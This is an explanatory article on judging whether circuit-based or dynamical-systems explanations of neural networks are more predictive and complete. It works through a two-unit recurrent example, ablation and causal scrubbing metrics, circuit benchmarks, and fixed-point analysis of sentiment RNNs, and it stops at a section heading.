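# How to judge whether a dynamical or a circuit explanation of a neural network is more predictive and complete

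## Two explanations of the same network

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. This vector holds everything the network retains from earlier in the sequence. Engineers used recurrent networks for handwriting recognition and translation until transformers, which process all the positions of a text in parallel, replaced them for most of that work. Neuroscientists still train recurrent networks as models of populations of neurons. Training searches for weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit drives another. It produces a network that does the task, but no description of how the network does it.

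Researchers describe a network in two main ways. A circuit explanation accounts for a behaviour through named components and the connections between them, for example one unit feeding another, which suppresses a third. A dynamical explanation describes how the hidden state moves, such as where it settles, drifts, rotates or switches. (Methods that score each input word for its influence on the output belong to neither kind, and *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) objects that they largely treat the recurrent core as a black box.) The two kinds of explanation developed mostly separately. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes the dynamical approach as common for recurrent networks and work on their underlying connections as recent, while circuit research has concentrated on transformers. Both kinds can be correct about the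 same network, so it is hard to say which is better without agreed criteria for comparing them.

### Units, circuits and motion

A recurrent network applies the same rule, h' = F(h, x), at every step, where h is the current hidden state, x the current input and h' the next hidden state. A readout then turns the hidden state into an output y. This notation is close to that in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019).

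The rule contains a loop, since h' becomes the h of the next step. Unrolling removes the loop by making one copy of the network for each step of the sequence and connecting each copy to the next. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Recurrent Neural Networks* explains, this produces an ordinary feedforward network whose layers all share the same weights. The unrolled network is also a computational graph, in which nodes compute numbers and arrows carry them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a circuit as a subgraph of such a graph, whose nodes are either components, such as units or attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text), or directions in the network's activity that stand for a concept.

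Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means overwriting its activity and seeing what changes. The replacement is usually zero, the component's average, or its value on another input, and the choice can greatly affect the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a transformer's circuit and replaced everything else. The model kept its original prediction in 33 percent of cases when the replacement values were zeros and in 3 percent when they came from a different input.

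The dynamical vocabulary starts from states that do not move. A fixed point is a hidden state that the update rule leaves unchanged, with the input switched off or held constant. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, start from fixed points, which they locate by a numerical search for states of little or no motion, because the dynamics close to a fixed point are approximately linear and therefore easy to analyse. The tool for that analysis is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the update rule: its entries tell how much each unit's next value changes when some unit's present value changes slightly. Along certain directions the matrix only stretches or shrinks a small deviation, and the stretching factor is an eigenvalue. A deviation with eigenvalue 0.5 halves at every step, one with eigenvalue 1 persists, and one with eigenvalue 1.1 grows. (Complex eigenvalues come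 in pairs and make the deviation rotate as well.)

If one eigenvalue lies just below 1 and the others lie far below it, the hidden state moves quickly onto a curve, called a slow manifold, and then slowly along it. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) explains how such curves arise from a continuous attractor, a line or ring made entirely of fixed points, which can hold a value indefinitely. Almost any change to the weights, however small, destroys the continuous attractor. But if the change is small and the state returned to the line or ring fast enough in the original network, an attracting curve of the same shape survives, with a slow drift along it and perhaps a few isolated fixed points.

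### Two units

Two linear units are enough to show both kinds of explanation at work. Call their values h₁ and h₂:

h₁' = 0.5 h₁ + 0.48 h₂ + x

h₂' = 0.48 h₁ + 0.5 h₂

y = h₁ + h₂

The input enters unit 1 only. Suppose the network starts at zero, receives a single input of 1, and then receives nothing.

The dynamical account starts by adding and subtracting the two update equations. The sum s = h₁ + h₂ obeys s' = 0.98 s + x, and the difference d = h₁ − h₂ obeys d' = 0.02 d + x. Because the rule is linear, the Jacobian is the matrix of the four recurrent weights at every state, and its eigenvalues are 0.98 and 0.02. Without input, the only fixed point is zero, and the slow manifold is the line h₁ = h₂. The difference nearly vanishes in one step, and then both units shrink together by 2 percent per step.

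How long the network holds the input can be calculated without running it. The output k steps after the input is 0.98ᵏ, which is about 0.82 after ten steps and about 0.13 after a hundred. It first falls below one half at step 35. Maheswaranathan and colleagues convert an eigenvalue λ into a time constant, |1/ln|λ||, which is the number of steps in which a deviation shrinks to about 37 percent of its size. For an eigenvalue of 0.98, the time constant is 49.5 steps.

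In the circuit account of the same weights, the two units excite each other. A unit alone would lose half its value at every step, but its partner returns nearly all of that loss (0.48 against 0.5). Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, describe the same arrangement in circuits of near-linear neurons, where feedback along one direction of the state must precisely cancel the natural decay for the memory to last. The circuit account makes it easy to predict something different, the effect of silencing unit 2. The remaining network is h₁' = 0.5 h₁ + x, which loses half of its memory at every step.

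| Steps since the input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Output with unit 2 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4804 | 0.48 | 0.9604 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.001 |
| 35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | below 10⁻³⁰ |

(Even here the replacement value matters. If the inputs average 0.1, the intact network's output averages 5. Setting unit 2 to zero brings that down to 0.2, whereas freezing unit 2 at its own average leaves it at 5. The trace of any single input halves at each step either way.)

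Each account can also be tested on the other's prediction. The description "the two units excite each other" is true of a cross-connection of 0.4, where activity shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step, and of 0.52, where activity grows without limit. The circuit account therefore needs the actual weights to predict the memory span, and it has to add up every route through the unrolled graph. At each step the signal either stays where it is (times 0.5) or crosses over (times 0.48), so after ten steps there are 1,024 routes from the input to the output, and their contributions add up to (0.5 + 0.48)¹⁰, or about 0.82. Only one route never touches unit 2, and it contributes 0.001 of that total. The memory span can thus be calculated from the circuit, but the sum reduces to a single power only because each unit in this network passes on 0.98 of its value in total, and a network of a hundred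 nonlinear units has no such shortcut.

It is no easier to get from the dynamical explanation to the circuit one. The equation s' = 0.98 s + x is a reduced model, a simpler system proposed as what the network in effect computes, and it gives the right output for every input sequence. But it has no unit 2, so it can't be used to predict the effect of silencing that unit. A second network, with h₁' = 0.98 h₁ + 0.96 h₂ + x and h₂' = 0.02 h₂, the same readout and the same start at zero, has the same two eigenvalues and the same output on every input sequence. Its unit 2 stays at zero, however, so silencing that unit changes nothing. The two networks differ in the directions that go with the eigenvalues, since the slow direction is the line h₁ = h₂ in the original and unit 1 alone in the variant. One can rebuild the weights from the eigenvalues and directions together, and work out the effect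 of silencing from the weights, but that is already circuit analysis.

Real networks are nonlinear, so their Jacobians change from state to state, and describing the dynamics with any one Jacobian is only approximate. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. In an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps, the slowest mode lasted around 1,000 steps. The average review was about 175 words long, so the first word could still affect the classification at the end. Linear approximations at nearby fixed points predicted the next hidden state to within about 10 percent, but over many steps the errors accumulated and the predicted path diverged from the true one.

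Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid some of this by fitting a curved manifold and a nonlinear rule for motion along it. Their network reports the sign of one of two sensory signals, and a context cue selects which signal. A fifth-order polynomial in one variable was enough to reproduce the decisions of this 100-unit network. The reduced dynamics have a stable fixed point for each choice and an unstable one between them. The input sets the position of the unstable point, which determines the choice. Like the equation for s, the polynomial does not describe individual units of the network.

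### Predictive and complete

The two-unit network also shows how being predictive differs from being complete. An explanation is predictive to the extent that it correctly forecasts cases that weren't used to build it. It is complete if it leaves out nothing that matters to the behaviour in question. The equation for s predicts the output about as well as possible, but it is incomplete if the behaviour to explain includes what happens when unit 2 goes silent. A printout of every weight in a large network is complete but not predictive, because a reader still has to run the network to find out what it will do.

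*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between a predictive explanation and a complete one. It describes a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to pick the right name to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives somebody a drink. Some of these are backup heads, which do little until an experimenter knocks out the heads that normally copy the name, and then take over the copying. An explanation that left out the backup heads should predict the intact model's answers about as well, but it would be wrong about the effect of the knockout.

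How predictive and complete an explanation is depends on the behaviour being explained. If the readout of the two-unit network is changed from h₁ + h₂ to h₁ − h₂, the output after one step is 0.02. The slow manifold is still there, but it no longer explains anything about the output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore ask researchers to specify the phenomenon precisely enough to settle what kind of organisation an explanation has to capture. Much circuit research does this with a dataset. Barez and colleagues describe the convention, in which a set of prompts defines the capability and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that set.

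A circuit can pass that test without being specific to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. With one of their two extraction methods, ablating a task's own circuit of attention heads and larger processing blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. Unit 2 is not specific to one task either, because silencing it damages any behaviour that depends on the sum of the two units persisting.

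How predictive and complete an explanation is depends on the inputs used to test it. Suppose the two-unit network was trained only on sequences of up to five steps. A natural explanation would be that it adds up its inputs. For five inputs of 1, this predicts 5, and the true output is 4.80, a difference that looks like rounding error. For a hundred inputs of 1, it predicts 100, but the true output is 43.4, and adding more 1s will never bring it above 50. If the cross-connections were 0.5 instead of 0.48, the network would be an adder, and five-step sequences barely distinguish the two networks. Ságodi and colleagues make the general point that a continuous attractor and an imperfect copy of it act alike for a limited time but can have categorically different long-run behavior. Longer sequences and unfamiliar content are both kinds of out-of-distribution input, meaning input of a kind that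 was not in the training data. Wang and colleagues give better out-of-distribution prediction as one reason for wanting a mechanism, so a score based only on training-like inputs leaves out much of what an explanation is for.

Researchers now use four kinds of test to score explanations. To measure loss recovered, they ablate everything the explanation doesn't name and calculate how much of the gap between a scrambled baseline's error and the full network's error closes. Causal scrubbing is a related but stricter test. Prediction tests compare the explanation's predictions with the network's outputs on longer sequences and unfamiliar inputs. Perturbation tests change the hidden state, a weight or a unit and check whether the network responds as the explanation implies. Description length counts the bits needed to state the explanation and correct its errors.

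## The case for judging by ablating components

Researchers can test a circuit explanation by scrambling everything it doesn't name and running the network again. If the behaviour breaks down, the explanation has left out something that matters. If it survives, the named parts are enough to produce it, although other parts of the network may be able to do the same job.

The fullest defence of this test is *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a series of posts by Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Interpretability papers of the time used ad hoc checks, which readers could judge only if they understood both the explanation and the network in depth. Redwood wanted a procedure that derives the test mechanically from the explanation, so that researchers could rerun it after every revision. Ablation also tests whether a unit contributes to the output, which a correlation can't establish. A unit may track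 the sentiment of a review perfectly and still play no part in classifying it, in which case scrambling the unit doesn't make the classification worse.

### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Wang and colleagues express the idea in formulas for their name-completing circuit in GPT-2 small. A language model gives every candidate next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In a sentence where John gives something to Mary, the logit difference is Mary's score minus John's. F(C) is the average logit difference over the test sentences when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, and F(M), the same average for the intact model M, is 3.56.

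A circuit C is faithful to a model M if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F is the logit difference. The circuit of 26 heads kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference, leaving a gap of 0.46.

Faithfulness alone leaves a loophole. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, and answers correctly if either one works. C₁ by itself is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that names only C₁ omits half the mechanism. Completeness therefore requires that for every subset K of the circuit,

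|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

is small, where ∖ means "without". Knocking the same components out of the circuit and out of the model should leave them performing equally well. If C is C₁ and K is all of C₁, the circuit has nothing left while the model still answers through C₂, and the gap is large.

Minimality excludes components that do nothing. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some subset K of the other components for which

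|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

is large. K is needed because of redundancy. In a circuit made of C₁ and C₂ together, removing one component of C₁ changes nothing while C₂ works, but it destroys the behaviour once C₂ is gone.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could not check them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which built K up one component at a time to widen the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's logit difference. (The faithfulness score is also 87 percent, by coincidence.) Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit therefore failed the hardest version of their test.

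They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or two heads that reduce the model's preference for the correct name. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, which made it the better explanation by faithfulness alone. Random subsets and class knockouts showed that it was less complete, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Every head in the larger circuit passed the minimality test by changing the logit difference by at least 1 percent for some choice of K, which is a low bar. Other circuits are less minimal. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reports that two published circuits could lose 20 percent of their edges with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

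### What to put in a component's place

All these tests depend on the value used to replace a component's output. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant. They used mean ablation instead, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This average removes information about which name appeared and whether a name was repeated, but preserves the fact that the head is outputting a name.

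Redwood Research also objects to replacing a component's activity with its average, because an average of many activations may not resemble any of them. If the activations lie on a ring, for example, their average falls in the empty middle. The group argues that when researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that its activity carries no information about the present input that the behaviour needs, not that the network would run just as well without it. Resampling ablation tests this by replacing the component's activity with its activity on another input, drawn at random. The component's outputs keep their usual range and variation but lose their connection to the present input.

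The choice of what to replace a component's output with can change whether the component appears to matter. For example, a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off components during training, might normally use modules 1 and 2, and use module 3 only when module 2 is off. Setting module 2 to zero recreates the dropout condition, so module 3 takes over and module 2 seems not to matter. Resampling gives module 2 plausible but wrong values, so module 3 stays inactive and performance drops.

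Optimal ablation replaces a component with the constant that does the least harm on average, which an optimiser has to find. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared it with other replacements for finding circuits. It did about as well as replacing the component with its mean. Both did worse than counterfactual values, which are the component's activity on a matched input with some crucial detail changed. Counterfactual values did better partly because the benchmark also uses them to score circuits.

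### Causal scrubbing, step by step

A list of heads shows where a computation happens, but not what each head computes. Causal scrubbing tests hypotheses about both. A hypothesis pairs the network's computational graph with a simpler graph whose nodes are steps a person can understand, and maps each node of the simpler graph to a node of the network. Every connection in the simpler graph must also exist in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network.

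Redwood Research's example is a network that reads three numbers. Nodes A, B and C feed into node D, which determines the output. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether at least one of these is true, while C and the third number don't matter.

The hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement. A node may take its activity from any input that gives the same value in the simple graph. On the input (5, 6, 7), A may take its activity from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Anything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant may take its activity from any input. This applies to C and to the second and third numbers where they enter A.

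Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as it can at once, working backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7). Its label will serve to score the result.
2. D is true for the reference, so draw another input for which D is true, say (1, 9, 2).
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (1, 9, 2) about the first number, which is not greater than 3. (2, 0, 8) will do. For B, draw one that agrees about the second number, such as (0, 7, 1).
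4. Continue in this way down to the raw inputs. Wherever a node also receives signals that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, take all of them from one random input.
5. Run the network on this patchwork and compute the loss against the reference label.

In this example A receives a 2 and B receives a 7, so D should still come out true, even though neither number comes from the reference input. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss over many such runs should match the loss of the intact network. The usual score is

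loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_intact),

where L_shuffled is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct labels among the network's outputs. The procedure is slow on deep networks, because each path from input to output needs its own draws and the number of paths can grow exponentially with depth.

### The parenthesis checker

Redwood Research tried the method on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. Its broad hypothesis was that two attention heads check the totals and a third checks the running count. The group then added that the first two heads also check whether the string begins with an opening parenthesis. More detailed versions of the hypothesis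 specified where these heads get their information.

The table gives the results on random strings. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over strings. The row for a constant guess follows from the share of balanced strings, which is 26 percent.

| What is scored | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
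| Broad hypothesis | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Broad hypothesis with the opening check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with inputs to the totals heads specified | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, with inputs to the running-count head specified | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both sets of inputs specified | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Constant guess, 74% "unbalanced" | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Network with shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

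More detailed hypotheses score lower because they permit more replacements. The most detailed one uses up to 51 separately drawn strings per run, 42 of them for the running-count head. Evidence of a problem at one position is enough for that head to classify a string as unbalanced, so a small error in the hypothesis has 42 chances to make the output wrong. The least detailed hypothesis, that the whole network computes whether the string is balanced, scores 100 percent but doesn't explain how the network does it. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how detailed the explanation is.

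The most detailed hypothesis recovers 72 percent of the loss, yet its loss of 1.22 is more than twice the 0.573 from a constant guess that ignores the string. This is possible because zero percent on this scale is the average loss after shuffling, 4.30, which is much worse than the constant guess. The intact network is nearly always certain of its answer. After shuffling, 61 percent of its answers still match the label by chance, but each of the others has a loss of about 11, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of 1 in 60,000. If zero percent were the constant guess's loss instead, the scores of 93, 88 (for the broad hypothesis) and 72 percent would become 48, 9 and minus 113 percent.

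The detailed hypothesis still captures something, since the scrubbed network is right 82 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the constant guess. Its loss is high because it is so confident when it is wrong. One of the researchers conceded that the original post should have included the constant guess, but expected the scrubbed network to do much better than that guess once someone rescaled its outputs to a sensible level of confidence.

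The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defends the shuffled baseline on the ground that the goal is to explain why the network makes its guesses, and someone with no explanation would have to treat its answers as unrelated to its inputs. The appendix also warns that the percentage of loss recovered is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and serves mainly to compare hypotheses. That use is reasonable, but a score of 72 percent does not mean that a hypothesis explains 72 percent of the mechanism.

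The score was also a good guide to revising a hypothesis in a second experiment, on induction heads. These are attention heads that help continue a repeated pattern. After "A B … A", for example, they make the model more likely to predict B. In a two-layer transformer, the textbook account of how they find the earlier A recovered only 35 percent of the loss. Redwood Research revised the hypothesis to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, added information from the current position, and gave three first-layer heads special treatment. The revised hypothesis recovered 86 percent, but it is much more complicated than the textbook account.

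A few months later, one of the authors wrote in a comment that their biggest regret about the research was having thought they knew how to interpret the scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," they wrote. The comment mentions scores of 20 and 50 percent, which are not the published ones. The author could not tell whether such explanations were mostly right with a few details missing or too incomplete to be useful. They proposed using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

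Wang and colleagues had already tried this with their circuit, which detects the repeated name to avoid it. When they added a sentence that repeated the other name too, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the added sentence used the already repeated name instead. They admit that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

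A later review by one of the Redwood authors still calls the metric by far the most reasonable one. The reviewer thinks researchers rarely use it partly because it shows that their explanations are bad. The results helped persuade the group to give up interpretability research. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under causal scrubbing.

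### Wrong explanations with good scores

An explanation can leave out something important and still recover all of the loss. Suppose a network should add up four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high, so its average error is 2. A false hypothesis says that the network ignores the last number. Scrubbing tests this by replacing that number with a random 1 or −1. In half the cases nothing changes, in a quarter the error falls to 0, and in a quarter it rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100 percent of the loss.

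Comparing the errors input by input would reveal the problem, since scrubbing changes the error on each input by 1 on average. Redwood Research chose to compare averages because part of what a network does is noise, and an explanation that had to match every output would also have to explain the noise. This trade-off is real, but it doesn't justify leaving out the input-by-input figures.

Cancellation also occurred in the parenthesis checker. One version of the hypothesis about the running-count head recovered 77 percent. When the researchers made it more detailed by splitting the signal at each position into several terms and drawing each term from a different string, it recovered 84 percent, because mixing the terms removed some misleading evidence that they carried together. The researchers did not consider this improvement legitimate. To remedy the problem, they let an adversary add detail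 to a hypothesis, for instance by requiring that certain terms come from the same string. If the adversary can lower the score, the hypothesis had ignored something that matters. Wang and colleagues' greedy search for K tests a circuit in a similar way.

Ablation also cannot distinguish hypotheses that agree on all the test inputs. If a and b are always positive, a network that computes whether 1/a is less than 1/b passes as one that computes whether a is greater than b, even though the two computations give different answers when a = −1 and b = 2. Nearly equivalent hypotheses cause a milder problem. In the parenthesis checker, the broad hypothesis without the opening check recovered 88 percent, and one could not tell from that score that the heads were also checking something else. The usual reply is to break the hypothesis into smaller steps, since a graph of the intermediate steps can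 distinguish sorting algorithms that would all fit a single node labelled "sorts the list". Smaller steps do not help with two features that always occur together in the data, so the choice of test inputs still limits what a good score can establish.

A third difficulty is that the score depends on how the experimenter ablates. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in an ablation experiment, including the size of the components, the replacement value and whether to cut whole components or single connections. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made all the same choices. When they re-scored the name-completing circuit, which had originally scored 87 percent, other reasonable methods gave scores above 100 percent or below zero. The method that matches the original hypothesis most closely, cutting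 connections at the word positions that the circuit specifies, gave a median well above 100 percent. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual examples.

Miller and colleagues argue that some of this variation arises because different types of ablation test different things. They examined a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, which computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which puts back identical information. Once they matched the definition of the correct circuit to the type of ablation, three automatic search methods all recovered the circuit perfectly.

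The size and kind of component also matter in the two-unit network. A circuit consisting of one unit fails the test, because scrambling unit 2 ruins the memory. A circuit consisting of one direction, the sum h₁ + h₂, passes because the sum evolves independently of the difference h₁ − h₂, so scrambling the difference at every step leaves the output unchanged.

So researchers have to say what they want to explain before they choose an ablation. They should replace activations with zeros if they want to include the mechanism by which GPT-2 small decides that a name should come next, and with average activations if they want to take that decision for granted. But this reply does not cover differences that come from how scores are calculated. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed a percentage for each sentence and then averaged, instead of averaging first, even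 though the task was the same.

### Benchmarks and rival circuits

Mueller and colleagues tried to standardise this by fixing the tasks, the counterfactual inputs and the formulas. They measure the share of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers, relative to a model with everything ablated. They compute this share for circuits ranging from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve with two scores. The first is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The second is the area between the curve and the value 1, where 0 is best. A circuit that recovers 130 percent because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer does well on the first score, but on the second it counts as 0.3 away from the model. The second is the better guide to completeness, because components that hurt performance are also part of the mechanism.

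On the name task in GPT-2 small, the best method had a distance of 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On hard school science questions in the much larger Llama-3.1 8B, the best distance was 0.18. The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit. On that model, the best method ranked a true edge above a false one 81 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. Measuring the effect of each edge exactly, one at a time, did so only 28 percent of the time, though it had the best score on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suspect that a smaller sample hurt this method, and note that the effects of cutting single edges may not predict the effect of cutting many together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the benchmark, in which entrants did well by combining several methods and by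 filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

That instability may come from the networks themselves. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five language models on a copying task, where the model should continue "A B C D … A B C" with D. They ran an automatic circuit search three times on each of several groups of tokens, ranging from common to rare, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger, as if the models handled rare tokens differently.

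Tests of function did not support this. Edges specific to one group of tokens also helped on the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between groups showed that the representations were interchangeable. Even repeated searches on the same group produced different circuits. To check their tests, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests detected two mechanisms.

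The model with two parallel sub-circuits shows how this can happen. A search for a small, faithful circuit returns only C₁ or C₂, and a slight difference in the data determines which. Either circuit is faithful but incomplete in the sense of Wang and colleagues. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites work that found the same kind of redundancy in toy networks small enough to check every candidate, where several circuits reproduced one behaviour and one circuit allowed several interpretations. It also cites different faithful circuits for the same task in large language models, including a very sparse one in which no single edge was indispensable.

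There is some evidence in the other direction. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits often failed on variants of the task they came from, which would make sense if the model used several mechanisms for what looks like one task. On a scale where 1 matches the model and 0 is no better than ablating everything, a GPT-2 circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit found on the three-person sentences scored −0.85 on those same sentences. At least in this example, the search had not found a working circuit for either kind of sentence, so the failure to transfer is weak evidence that the model uses several mechanisms.

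The way researchers score a circuit can hide how poorly its selected connections perform alone. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. They recommend scoring the selected connections alone, testing each circuit on every group of inputs, and repeating the search to see which connections appear in most runs.

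## The case for judging by the motion of the hidden state

The dynamical test replaces the network with a simpler model, whereas an ablation test damages the network and measures how much it can still do. Researchers start the simpler model in the network's current state, give it the same inputs and compare the two runs. On this view, an explanation is complete when the simpler model follows the path of the hidden state, produces the same outputs and ends in the same state, even if it doesn't mention individual units.

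Supporters of this approach leave individual units out of their explanations because the units often reveal little. In the sentiment networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the activity of individual units looks hard to interpret, yet two or three directions account for about 90 percent of the variation in the hidden state. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, also aim for models that capture a network's essential behaviour and leave out its microscopic details.

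### Finding the fixed points

Sussillo and Barak treat their search for fixed points as a minimisation problem. For a network that moves in steps, the quantity to minimise is

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²,

with the input x held constant. F(h, x) − h is the step that the hidden state is about to take, so q is half the squared length of that step, and it is zero only at a fixed point. (Sussillo and Barak worked with networks that change continuously in time, where a persisting direction has eigenvalue 0 instead of 1, but they expected no difficulty with discrete steps.) The procedure is:

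1. Run the trained network on its task and pick a few hundred of the states it passes through.
2. From each of these states, let an optimiser adjust h to lower q.
3. Keep the points where q falls below a chosen threshold.
4. Compute the Jacobian at each point, along with its eigenvalues and their directions.

The eigenvalues show which directions around each point are stable, slow, unstable or rotating. Running the network until it settles would find the stable points but miss the saddles, which attract the state along most directions and repel it along a few. Saddles matter because they often lie on the boundary between two outcomes.

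The threshold determines what counts as a fixed point. In the two-unit network with no input, q = 0.0001 s² + 0.2401 d², where s is the sum of the units and d is their difference. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, every state on the slow manifold with s between −1 and 1 counts as a fixed point, although only zero is truly fixed. With a threshold of 10⁻⁸, only states with s within 0.01 of zero count. Published analyses have used both values. Sussillo and Barak include slow points on purpose, because a network that only has to remember something for a few seconds doesn't need a true fixed point.

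Sussillo and Barak tried the method on three networks. The first had 1,000 units and worked as a three-bit memory, in which each of three outputs had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input. Searching from 600 starting states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three signs. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. To test whether the saddles control switching between memories, they gradually raised the strength of one pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse got stronger, the hidden state passed closer to a saddle and then switched to the other memory state.

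The second network produced a sine wave at whichever of 51 frequencies its input specified. For each frequency, the hidden state traced a loop around a fixed point. Although the loop was far from the fixed point, the eigenvalues at that point gave approximately the right frequency in all 51 cases.

The third network output the average of its last two input pulses, so it had to remember two numbers. It held them on an approximate plane of slow points. For this network, Sussillo and Barak built a stand-in that used the linear dynamics of the nearest slow point at each moment. When a new pulse arrives, the network has to store it and move the previous value into the older position. The stand-in was much better at the first operation than at the second. Its mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the old one, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.08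 and 0.27 for pulses roughly between −1 and 1.

### A line attractor for sentiment

Maheswaranathan and colleagues extended the method from toy tasks to real text. They hypothesized that as a network processes a review, positive words push its hidden state one way along a line of nearly fixed points and negative words push it the other way. If so, the fixed points should form a curve aligned with the readout, and without input the state should quickly reach that curve and stay there. Positive and negative words should also move the state in opposite directions, with effects that add up along the curve. All four predictions held. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points per architecture, and from randomly chosen states the network came almost to rest within a few steps.

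The linear approximation also shows how each word contributes. A word x read k steps before the end changes the final state by

Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · Jₓ x),

where Jₓ is the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input and the sum runs over the modes a. The left eigenvector ℓₐ determines how strongly a mode responds to the word, the eigenvalue λₐ how long the response lasts, and the right eigenvector rₐ the direction in which it moves the state. For the slowest mode, λ is close to 1, so it hardly matters when the word appeared. The number ℓ · Jₓ x was near zero for neutral words and large, with opposite signs, for positive and negative ones. In effect, the network counts positive and negative words.

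This account of the main mechanism is detailed and well supported, but the linearised network was a poor replacement for the LSTM. It classified reviews much less accurately, presumably because its errors build up from word to word. A linear model trained directly on the task did only about 3 percent worse than the LSTM, so linear dynamics are nearly good enough for the task. The failure came from using this linearisation to copy this LSTM.

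The counting account also can't explain sensitivity to word order, as in "not bad". On Yelp reviews, a classifier that ignores word order got 93.4 percent right, compared with 95.1 for the LSTM and 95.8 for the best recurrent network. On a set of film reviews, the classifier beat all four recurrent architectures. Counting could account for most of the accuracy, but not for whatever the networks do with negation. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studies this gap using an artificial task in which "not" affects the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. The trained network again had a line attractor, and the analysis linked "not" and "extremely" to additional modes that decay faster.

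### Reduced models that run on their own

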